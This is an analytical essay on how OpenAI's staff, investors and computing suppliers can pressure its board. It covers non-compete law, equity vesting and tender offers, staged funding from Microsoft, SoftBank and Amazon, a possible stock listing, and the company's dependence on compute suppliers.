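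British researchers may soon find it easier to move to a competitor. In November 2025 the UK government asked for views on several reforms to non-compete clauses, including a complete ban and a ban for lower earners combined with a three-month limit for everyone else. The Competition and Markets Authority backed a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. A three-month limit would still give a London board more time than a Californian one has before departing staff can join a competitor, though perhaps too little to rebuild a research team.

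### Why most Californian boards never face a walkout

California's ban on noncompete agreements had covered every employer in the state for 150 years before OpenAI's staff wrote their letter, but mass threats to leave over a board's decision have been extremely rare. Apple has lost hundreds of people to OpenAI under the same law. They left for their own reasons and made no demands, so their departures didn't challenge any particular decision by Apple's board.

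Legal freedom to change employers does not guarantee that anyone will make an offer. Between about 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google, Intel and other technology companies had secret agreements not to approach one another's employees. Section 16600 was in force throughout, but it was of little use to engineers whom no competitor would approach. The Justice Department stopped the practice in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

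California's ban on noncompete agreements left OpenAI's employees free to join a competitor, but this freedom threatened the board only because they also had a shared grievance, a leader they wanted back and a company willing to hire them all. The ban let Microsoft promise them jobs that could start immediately, and it left the directors with no contract they could use to delay their departure. A California board that wants to keep its researchers has to make staying worth more to them than leaving, which OpenAI does mainly with equity.

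## Employee equity and the cost of leaving

Equity makes OpenAI's employees more willing to threaten to leave over a decision that would lower the company's value, but less willing to actually leave. The strength of each effect depends on how much of an employee's equity has vested, how much they have sold, and whether another company would replace the rest.

### How profit participation units worked

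Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units (PPUs). Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity* cites the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi for the terms. Each grant vested evenly over four years, and employees, unlike holders of stock options, did not have to buy their units. In job offers, OpenAI valued the units at the price investors had most recently paid staff for theirs.

A PPU was a claim on future profits, and OpenAI was losing money. If it never made a profit, anyone who kept their units would get nothing. Until the company became profitable, a unit was worth whatever an investor who expected profits would pay for it.

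OpenAI's 2019 terms, quoted in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, capped the returns of employees as well as investors. How the cap applied to staff is unclear. Some outsiders believed that a unit could rise to no more than ten times its original value. Such a cap would have given holders good reason to sell quickly once their units reached it. If that cap existed, it did not last. The earliest grants, made about seven years ago, have risen more than a hundredfold, according to Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026).

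### The sale pending in November 2023

In early 2023 investors bought units from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $27 billion, The Information reported. By November the company was preparing another sale at about $86 billion. If no units were issued in between, a holding worth $1 million in the first sale would have fetched about $3.2 million in the second. Patel and Nishball thought key employees' units would be worth $10 million or more.

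On the day of the staff letter, they wrote that the sale was not going to happen and called the units "now worthless". They expected Microsoft to replace the units with its own equity, which would vest over several years, so staff who had been close to receiving cash would have had to work at Microsoft for that long to get the same amount. Even with a matching offer, staff had a financial reason to prefer Altman's return to the move they were threatening.

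Losing the sale would have hurt employees whether they stayed or left, so it was a reason to fight the board's decision rather than a cost of leaving. It also lowered that cost, because the units employees would have given up by leaving were ones nobody wanted to buy.

After the directors gave way, the sale went ahead in February 2024, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gives a slightly higher valuation than the $80 billion in the Harvard Law Review chapter.

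### What a board decision costs an employee

Suppose an employee has $4 million of vested equity and $6 million unvested. If they leave on their own, they lose $6 million, or nothing if a rival matches the unvested part.

Suppose the board makes a decision that halves the company's value. The employee loses $5 million, or $3 million if they had already sold the vested part. Leaving now means giving up only $3 million in unvested equity, half as much as before. If a rival still offers the original $6 million, the employee gains $3 million by leaving.

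| Employee's equity (illustrative) | Loss if a decision halves the company's value | Cost of leaving before the decision | Cost of leaving after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million vested and kept, $6 million unvested | $5 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| $4 million vested and sold, $6 million unvested | $3 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| $10 million vested and kept | $5 million | nothing | nothing |
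| $10 million vested and sold | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $10 million unvested | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |

Selling equity weakens an employee's wish to resist the board but doesn't change the dollar cost of leaving. Vesting and matching offers both lower that cost, though vesting doesn't affect the wish to resist. A matching offer that also covers vested equity, as Microsoft's $25 billion estimate probably did, protects staff financially from the board decision they are fighting.

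An employee who resigns alone in protest recovers none of the $5 million, because the decision stands. Staff get that money back only if they threaten to leave together and the board yields. Suppose an employee thinks a joint threat has an even chance of working and expects to have to leave, with no matching offer, if it fails. Let d be the fraction by which the decision cuts the company's value, h the vested equity the employee still holds, and u the unvested equity. Success saves the employee d(h + u), and failure costs (1 − d)u. At even odds, the threat is worth making when

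d > u/(h + 2u)

Suppose an employee has $4 million in vested equity and $6 million in unvested equity, and a threat to quit has a 50% chance of reversing a board decision. The threat is financially worth making only if the decision would cut the company's value by more than 37.5%. If the employee has already sold the vested equity, the threshold rises to 50%. If a rival will match the unvested equity, a failed threat costs the employee nothing, so the threat is worth making over a fall of any size.

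On these assumptions, money alone gives staff little reason to risk their jobs over a decision that costs the company 5% or 10% of its value, but much more reason if the decision might ruin the company. Unvested equity also gives them the least reason to stay in that case, since it would be worthless if the company failed. OpenAI's directors were close to that situation in November 2023.

The calculation leaves out the employee's existing wealth. Someone who gives up $6 million by leaving loses most of what they might have had if they have $1 million in the bank, but only a sixth if they have $30 million. Selling shares can therefore make leaving easier, even though it costs the employee just as much.

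### Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

Contrary to the example's assumption, vested equity was not entirely safe at OpenAI until 2024. In May of that year, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing staff. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's account of an agreement that banned them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to a passage that Willison quotes, those who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

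A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. In two cases Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him it could prevent him from selling it. This threat was nearly as serious for someone holding units in a private company.

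Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Altman apologized for the provision, saying that he had not known about it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, according to a Vox passage that Hasnain quotes.

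Altman's signature was also on some of the company documents behind the policy, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, though this does not prove that he had read the provision. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration filed with a brief by 12 former employees in Musk's lawsuit.

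OpenAI backed down after the Vox stories. It said it would rewrite its exit documents and release former employees from the ban on criticism, and that it would not cancel their vested equity.

Because the provision dated from 2019, OpenAI could have invoked it in November 2023. The employee in the example would have risked $10 million, rather than $6 million, by leaving and refusing to sign. Those who signed kept their vested equity but had to stay silent. The provision therefore deterred a lone critic more than it deterred hundreds of people moving to Microsoft, which was prepared to pay for their vested equity as well. OpenAI's retreat made it cheaper for one employee to leave and speak out, but it probably had little effect on the odds of another mass walkout.

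### Money or loyalty in 2023

Very little evidence shows whether OpenAI's staff signed the letter to protect their equity or to keep working for Altman. Nobody has published a comparison of signatories by how much equity they held, and such a comparison could show little because about 97% of the staff signed.

The Information put OpenAI's staff at about 400 when the early 2023 sale closed. By November there were about 770 employees, so nearly half had joined since that sale. If the usual one-year wait for a first portion of equity applied to these newer employees, most had no vested equity to sell in the pending sale. Almost all of them signed the letter anyway, so the chance to cash out that winter cannot fully explain it. But their unvested units would have lost value too, so they still had money at stake.

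The resignations on the first night are better evidence of loyalty. Those who resigned gave up unvested units before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and the exit provision put their vested units at risk too. But they may have hoped for new equity in the start-up that Altman and Brockman were considering.

Employees' loyalty to Altman is hard to separate from their financial interest, partly because Altman was raising the money. Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* argues that his ability to attract investors at ever higher valuations did more to keep staff than their salaries. Sacra sells research to investors and may overrate the financial motive, but the link it describes is real. An employee who trusted Altman and one who cared only about the next share sale would both have wanted him back. A dispute in which the leader employees favored was bad for the share price would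 better separate the two motives, but OpenAI has not had one.

### Tender offers since 2024

OpenAI has let staff sell far more equity since the crisis than before it.

| Sale | Amount sold | Valuation | Limit per person | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | not disclosed | $86 billion | not reported | led by Thrive Capital |
| Late 2024 | about $1.5 billion | $157 billion | $10 million | SoftBank |
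| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million | Thrive, SoftBank and three others |
| August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion | not reported | OpenAI |

The rules for these sales once added to the cost of leaving. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reports that earlier offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalized those who had joined competitors. In June 2024, a month after the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally. But in the SoftBank sale that December, every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each if too many people wanted to sell. The lower guarantee probably affected few of them, because SoftBank had offered to buy up to $1.6 billion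 in shares, slightly more than people ended up selling.

Only about 400 current and former employees qualified, because sellers needed equity that OpenAI had granted more than two years earlier. The company had over 2,000 staff by then, so at least four-fifths of them could not sell. Goldman points out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark seemed to meet the conditions, though Anthropic would not say whether anyone there took part. If they still held units, they had kept a financial interest in OpenAI while building its closest competitor.

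By October 2025, many of the people hired after ChatGPT's release had passed the two-year mark. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the new $30 million limit. Those 75 must have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, which leaves an average of roughly $8 million for each of the others. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*, which carries Reuters' reporting. OpenAI used the same figure in its restructuring later that month, though Business Today puts the valuation at around $400 billion.

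Sharecast News (2025) reported that OpenAI had authorized up to $10.3 billion of sales, but people sold only about two-thirds of that. Some of the rest may have belonged to people who had reached the limit, and others may have expected a higher price later. In a sale early in 2026, Anthropic's staff also sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy. The Chinese financial site 金融界 suggests that some of them were waiting for a stock market listing (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备*, 2026).

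In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself instead of bringing in investors, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. If it keeps doing so, employees' next chance to sell will depend on the company's cash and its willingness to spend it. Group's directors could presumably refuse to fund a sale during a dispute, though that would give staff another grievance.

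The three sales of known size raised about $15 billion. Brockman testified that his shares alone were worth roughly $30 billion. The staff's total holding is not public, but they have probably sold only a small part of it.

### Ordinary shares, faster vesting and a future listing

In October 2025, ordinary shares replaced PPUs, so the value of staff holdings no longer depended on future profit payouts. Investors may buy shares in a company that has never made a profit, and Raines gives Uber's public offering as an example. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it gave for each PPU. Siegler notes that the only known conversion is Microsoft's, from 49% of future profits to 27% of the stock, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff gained from the exchange.

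In December 2025 OpenAI also dropped the one-year wait before new employees' equity began to vest. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, calls this a move to win scarce engineers from other AI labs. Under the old rule, someone with an $8 million grant who left after 11 months kept nothing. If equity now vests evenly each month, the same person would keep about $1.8 million. The change makes it easier to join OpenAI and to leave it. It matters most for recent hires, though they may still have to wait two years to sell what they keep.

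Staff might not be able to sell their shares as soon as OpenAI lists, because companies going public usually impose a lock-up, which stops insiders from selling for a set period, often about six months. The wealth adviser Aspiriant warns staff in its guide *Know what's at stake with your OpenAI equity* that a lock-up could delay their money. OpenAI has not announced any terms.

A lock-up would normally bind former employees as well as current ones, so it would not make leaving more expensive. But for a few months, nearly everyone would be exposed to the same share price and unable to sell. A board that dismissed the chief executive then could expect a furious reaction. After the lock-up ended, leaving would cost less than it does now, because former employees could sell their shares without needing OpenAI to let them into a tender offer.

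### Whether larger fortunes tighten the limit

OpenAI staff have more money at stake in the company's valuation than they did a year ago. The funding round of early 2026 priced existing shares about 46% above the October 2025 sale, so a holding worth $10 million in that sale was worth roughly $14.6 million by the August sale. A board decision that halved the company's value would cost the employee with that holding $7.3 million rather than $5 million.

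But growth of this kind raises the cost of leaving just as fast, so doubling both h and u in the formula above leaves the threshold at 37.5%. The threshold depends on how much of an employee's equity has vested and how much of that they have sold. An employee who has kept $18 million in vested shares and has $6 million unvested would find a joint threat worthwhile once a decision cut the company's value by 20%. If the same person sold all the vested shares, the threshold would go back up to 50%. Long-serving staff who have vested a lot and sold little, whether by choice or because of the sale limits, therefore have the strongest financial reason to fight the board, and Brockman is an extreme case.

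Employees who have sold a lot of equity are harder to predict. A researcher with $30 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, either because the board dismissed Altman or because it failed to restrain him, but might also ignore the dispute or retire. Calcalist noted a wave of senior departures around the time of the August 2026 sale, but nothing in its report connects them to money. Someone who would have left whatever the board decided puts no pressure on it, even if the company badly needs them.

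These wealthy employees are probably a minority. OpenAI now has thousands of staff, and the 600 or so sellers in October 2025 included people who had already left. Most current employees have probably sold little or nothing, and much of their equity has yet to vest. Leaving would cost them a lot of money unless another company compensated them for the equity they gave up.

Matching the equity of all OpenAI's employees would now be very expensive for another company. If staff owned a tenth of OpenAI, an illustrative figure, their equity would have been worth about $85 billion at the August price, more than three times what Microsoft was ready to spend in 2023. Few companies could promise that much over a weekend. Matching the equity of a few dozen people would be more feasible, and Business Today reports that Meta has offered selected researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

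Since 2025, equity has probably made most of the staff more willing to sign a letter against a decision that threatens the company's value, and less able to follow through by leaving. It does much less to keep the senior researchers whom rivals most want. OpenAI's directors could weaken the staff's financial motive to resist them by letting employees sell more of their vested shares, but that would also give the most senior employees enough money to leave whenever they liked.

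## Money already invested and money still to come

OpenAI's employees can quit at any time, but its investors can't take back the money they have already put in. Investors can withhold only money that OpenAI hasn't yet received, so their power to pressure the board depends on how much is still to come and on what terms.

### Why money already spent gives little leverage

A shareholder in a private company who dislikes a board decision can try to sell, but must find a buyer and usually needs the company's permission. A sale doesn't reduce the company's cash, because the buyer pays the shareholder.

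Investing money can even weaken an investor's position. Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, models an entrepreneur who can bargain down the investor's share by threatening to leave once the money is spent. Neher's remedy is to invest in stages, so that the early payments build up assets that protect the later ones.

Staging also lets investors stop funding a project that isn't working. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 40% chance of being worth $200 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. An investor who pays everything at the start loses $20 million on average. If the first $20 million shows whether the project will work, the investor can spend the other $80 million only when it will, and gains $28 million on average. The company then has to satisfy the investor before each payment.

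*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) covers 794 companies and shows that investors made payments closer together in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending, where outsiders struggle to judge progress. Venture capitalists also tend to negotiate for control. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) covers 213 investments and shows that contracts often gave investors more power over the company if it did badly. OpenAI's investors could not get control of the nonprofit's board through such contracts, so the next payment was one of the few things they had to bargain with.

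### Microsoft's unpaid billions in 2023

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in stages. According to GeekWire, it put in $1 billion in 2019 with an option on a second billion, agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, and followed with $10 billion in January 2023.

Well before the crisis, the prospect of more investment from Microsoft affected what OpenAI worked on, without Microsoft needing to threaten the board. In her notes from 2022, Murati described a $100 million revenue target as the most-cited goal inside the company. She testified that Altman told her reaching it was important so that Microsoft would keep investing, and OpenAI enlarged its commercial team in response.

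Much of the money had not arrived when the board dismissed Altman, ten months after the January deal. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a significant part was to come as computing time on Microsoft's cloud rather than cash. The exact sum outstanding is not public. Nearly two years later, in its quarterly report for September 2025, Microsoft put its total commitment at $13 billion, of which it had delivered $11.6 billion.

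Forbes reported during the crisis that some investors hoped to force the board to act through a revolt by senior researchers, a possible lawsuit and a refusal by Microsoft to supply the computing credits. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. GeekWire's account of his messages with Altman includes no threat to cut OpenAI off.

On its own, a threat by Microsoft to withhold computing power from OpenAI would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out would have put at risk both Microsoft's return on its investment and its cloud earnings. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the money. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had written in 2019 that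 if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from its cloud business than from the capped return on its investment.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it more believable that Microsoft would also withhold money. If Altman's team had moved to Microsoft, the company could have given its new subsidiary the machines it was supplying to OpenAI, and it would have had little reason to keep supplying a company without researchers.

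OpenAI's other investors had no comparable payment to hold back. Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' profit participation units. That money would have gone to the employees, so pulling out would have angered them without taking any cash from the company.

### Deadlines tied to the restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The New York Times reported that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. If the board had missed that deadline, OpenAI could have had to repay billions of dollars that investors had already put in.

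SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, attached a similar condition to money it had not yet paid. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and it planned to have other investors provide $10 billion of that (SoftBank Group, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI was to receive $10 billion in the spring and the rest by the end of the year. CNBC reported that SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31. So $20 billion of the remaining $30 billion depended on a decision about OpenAI's legal form.

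OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft still had approval rights over "Major Decisions". Under the 2019 agreement, GeekWire reports, these decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, the outside investors in the for-profit subsidiary, with votes weighted by contribution. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so no majority was possible without it. The rights covered mergers, changes to the company's structure, payments to partners and dissolution. Microsoft could not vote for directors, however, and Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive who testified about the approval rights, said it had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI.

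Microsoft could use this veto with little harm to itself, unlike a threat to leave. SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, since every month of bargaining brought OpenAI closer to losing up to $20 billion.

The two sides disagreed over what the company was worth. Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's adviser, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, OpenAI's adviser, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft presumably favored a low figure because its capped claim on profits would then be a larger share of the company's value. In September 2025 they agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which the SoftBank-led investment later diluted to 27%. Outsiders can't tell how much of that stake Microsoft owed to its veto, because it would have received a large share for its claim on profits even without the veto.

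These conditions made it very hard for the board to avoid some kind of conversion, but they didn't determine who would control the converted company. The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and SoftBank still paid. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records the final payment on December 26, five days before the deadline.

### How the 2026 money arrived

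When OpenAI announced $122 billion of new funding in March 2026, The Information stressed that these were commitments and "not necessarily cash". Amazon had promised $50 billion but was paying only $15 billion at first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the other $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

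Under the commitment letter attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, at the same price as the first ones. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI reached the milestone or listed its shares in the United States, and the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon blacked out the milestone in the published letter, but Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that it was achieving AGI.

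Even after a listing or the milestone, Amazon could have refused to pay if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself. A merger like the one OpenAI's directors discussed with Anthropic in 2023 could therefore have cost the company up to $35 billion. Amazon could also have refused if there had been a "material adverse effect", the legal term for serious and lasting harm to a business. A mass walkout might have qualified, though American courts rarely find that such harm has occurred. The published conditions do not mention dismissing the chief executive, but Amazon blacked out others, including a set of "specified events" and some that concern its commercial agreements with OpenAI.

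SoftBank had promised $30 billion in three equal payments on fixed dates. At the start of April, Amazon and SoftBank together still owed OpenAI up to $55 billion, or 45% of the round. The money then arrived much sooner than required.

| 2026 | Payment | Still to come from Amazon and SoftBank |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 to April 1 | Amazon $15 billion, SoftBank $10 billion | $55 billion |
| April to June | Amazon $13.7 billion | $41.3 billion |
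| July 1 | SoftBank $10 billion | $31.3 billion |
| July | Amazon $21.3 billion | $10 billion |
| October 1 | SoftBank $10 billion | nothing |

The figures for Amazon's payments come from its quarterly report of July 31, as summarized by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 in *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. OpenAI had not gone public by then, and nothing in the summary suggests that it had reached the milestone. Reaching it would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the smaller payment in the spring seems to have been either voluntary or the most that regulators would allow at the time.

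Amazon had a good reason to pay quickly, because its price was fixed at February's level. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by September investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion. At that valuation, the shares Amazon bought for $35 billion would have been worth almost $50 billion. An investor with a fixed price wants to pay early when the company is doing well and to hold back when it is in trouble. By paying while OpenAI was thriving, Amazon gave up leverage over the board that would have mattered most in a crisis.

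Amazon's early payment also meant that none of its money still depended on a 2026 listing when Altman ruled one out that September, citing safety. If Amazon had waited, postponing the listing to 2027 could have delayed $35 billion, and the directors would have had a strong financial reason to list in 2026.

SoftBank had to borrow to make its promised investment in OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a temporary loan of $40 billion. For the last payment, SoftBank used the proceeds of an $11.1 billion bond sale, the largest ever by a company with a high-risk credit rating, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). SoftBank has since repaid the temporary loan, and its total investment in OpenAI has reached $64.6 billion, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).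 If a crisis at OpenAI had frightened SoftBank's lenders in the summer, SoftBank might have been unable to pay even though it wanted to.

Nvidia committed $30 billion to the same round. It is unclear whether it paid all at once.

### Who could afford to refuse

Whether an investor would really refuse to pay depends largely on what it already owns. Let S be the value of the shares the investor already owns and T the payment still due, at a price set before the dispute. Let d be the fraction by which the board's decision cuts the value of the shares, and x the further fraction by which the refusal cuts it. Paying T would buy shares worth only (1 − d)T, so refusing saves dT. It also costs the investor x(1 − d)S on the shares it already owns. Refusing makes sense when

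dT > x(1 − d)S

Suppose a board decision had halved OpenAI's value in April 2026, when Amazon owned shares it had bought for $15 billion and had up to $35 billion still to invest. The full $35 billion would then have bought shares worth only $17.5 billion, so Amazon would have avoided a $17.5 billion loss by refusing to pay, if its contract allowed that. Its existing shares would have been worth only $7.5 billion, so refusing would have made financial sense even if it destroyed OpenAI. This calculation leaves out Amazon's profits from supplying OpenAI with cloud computing, which gave it a separate reason to keep the company alive.

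SoftBank was in a much weaker position before its last payment. It owed $10 billion, and its existing stake was worth about $100 billion at the March valuation. If the same decision had halved OpenAI's value, the $10 billion would have bought shares worth only $5 billion, so refusing to pay would have saved SoftBank $5 billion. But its existing stake would already have fallen to about $50 billion, and it would have lost more than it saved if the refusal cut OpenAI's value by more than a further 10%. SoftBank had also promised to pay on a fixed date, so OpenAI could have sued if it refused without a contractual reason.

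Existing investors have more to complain about, but prospective investors can more credibly threaten to withhold money, because they own no shares and so have nothing to lose by staying away.

Investors also have less to gain than employees from acting together. If shareholders together refuse to invest more, they reduce the value of the shares they already own. If only one refuses, OpenAI can raise the same amount from someone else.

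### The funding round of late 2026

OpenAI keeps needing cash, and new investors can refuse to provide it each time. Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and an estimated $8 billion in 2025, and was forecast to lose $14 billion in 2026. At that rate, $122 billion would last more than eight years. But OpenAI was looking for another $30 billion by September, so it probably expects its spending to grow much faster than that forecast suggests.

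The new round has gone badly. In September OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation and given investors longer to commit, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

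Investors have pushed the price close to what they first offered, but they appear to object to the valuation and to OpenAI's need for cash. Nothing in the reports suggests that they want to change how the board governs the company. The $9 billion that OpenAI has yet to secure equals about 7% of what it raised in the spring, so losing it would not force the directors to reverse an important decision.

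Investors also have an alternative they lacked in 2023. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its stock market debut in November, so anyone who wants a stake in a leading AI developer can now buy its shares. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors not to fund competitors such as Anthropic, but it cannot reasonably expect that of everyone who buys shares on an exchange. Anthropic's shares priced below expectations, however, so the debut has not helped OpenAI's own sale. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) lists the low pricing among the pressures on the round.

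Investors may have power over the board because OpenAI will probably have to raise money again before it makes a profit. If the directors dismissed a chief executive whom investors trusted, OpenAI might have enough cash for the first month but find few buyers for new shares a year later. Directors who foresee this may decide against the dismissal even if nobody threatens them. The 2022 revenue target shows that OpenAI's managers have previously changed their behavior with the next payment in mind.

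However, OpenAI's largest investors might have to rescue it even after a decision they hated. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia all have tens of billions of dollars at stake, and they would lose far more from a failed funding round than they saved by not investing. The pressure to invest suggests that some existing investors are already paying partly to protect what they own. A board prepared to let OpenAI shrink could use this as leverage over them.

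On balance, I'd expect nothing as quick as the staff revolt of 2023 from investors alone.

OpenAI already has most of a year's funding, so investors who withhold new money can't put immediate financial pressure on the board. They have more power over a policy that keeps costing them money than over a one-time decision, because OpenAI will need more money from them while the policy is still in effect.

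### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Once it lists, an investor who dislikes a decision can sell within seconds, without having to find a buyer or ask permission. The largest holders may have to wait to sell, though. 钛媒体 reports that Amazon's preferred shares would convert into ordinary stock at a listing and that Amazon expects a lock-up.

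Shareholders who sell their shares to other investors take no cash out of OpenAI. If the company were worth $1.25 trillion and its shares fell by half after a board decision, shareholders would lose $625 billion, but OpenAI would have as much cash as before. It would, however, have to give up more of the company to raise money by selling new shares. Raising $20 billion would take about 3.1% of the company instead of 1.6%, and raising $100 billion would take about 14% instead of 7%. Directors therefore have to worry more about the share price when OpenAI needs more cash.

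Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, show that a large shareholder can influence managers merely by being able to sell. If other investors believe the shareholder knows something they don't, a sale pushes the price down, so managers whose pay depends on the price have a reason to avoid one. At OpenAI the threat of a sale would work mainly through executives and staff who hold shares, and through the Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. In many companies a low share price also makes a takeover more likely, but the Foundation's Class N shares largely protect OpenAI's directors from that.

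A public listing would also let everyone, including employees and directors, use the share price to estimate the financial cost of a decision within minutes. After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, employees could only guess what their units were worth. The share price could be misleading, however, because traders might know less than the directors about the reasons for a decision, and because a decision that is good for the mission may be bad for profits.

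Some shareholders might have to sell regardless of their view of the board. 每经网 reported in a May headline that SoftBank had cut its target for a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion. Such lenders can usually demand more collateral or sell the shares if the price falls far enough. If SoftBank has a loan like this when OpenAI lists, a sharp fall in the share price could trigger further sales from SoftBank's stake, one of the largest in the company.

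The listing could make the board less dependent on investors for several years, because OpenAI could go much longer without asking for money if it raised as much as Anthropic did. The directors would be least able to make an unpopular decision in the months just before the listing, when a crisis could delay it or drive away buyers.

### Threats to sue

Investors who can't withdraw their money can still go to court. On November 20, 2023, Reuters reported that some of OpenAI's investors were working with legal advisers on a possible case against the board because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman returned the next day, before anyone sued.

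Investors who sued the directors would probably have had a weak case. The directors owed their duty to the charitable mission, and OpenAI had warned investors in its operating agreement to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". A court would have been reluctant to punish directors for putting the mission ahead of profits when OpenAI had told investors in the contract that the directors would do so.

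The restructuring gave shareholders somewhat better grounds to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public mission. In a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5%, so Amazon could meet the requirement alone, but most investors could not.

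In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough to bring such a case, so after a listing thousands of investors could do what only a few large holders or a coalition could do today. Delaware courts would still give wide latitude to directors who were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and did not act irrationally. A lawsuit would take months or years and would not stop OpenAI's researchers from working or its money from arriving. Directors who had kept a good record of their reasons could probably wait safely for the verdict.

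## Computing suppliers and Microsoft's changing position

A supplier that cut off OpenAI's access to computers would do damage faster than a staff walkout could. Finished models keep running after researchers resign, but without computers ChatGPT and most of OpenAI's revenue would stop the same day. In November 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. OpenAI now has several, but losing one would still hurt it unless the others' machines could take over the work.

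### Why a lab can't quickly change supplier

OpenAI rents its chips from cloud companies, mostly on multi-year contracts. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips wired together, so a lab can't replace a lost data center with spare chips scattered around the country. It has to find a building with enough power and have chips installed there. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but later cut this to weeks.

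A lab that needs to replace a computing supplier also has few alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google and Meta use part of theirs to compete with OpenAI. OpenAI was then using 10 to 15% of all the AI computing power in operation. If half of that came from one supplier, replacing it would have taken 5 to 7.5% of the world's working supply, nearly all of which already had users.

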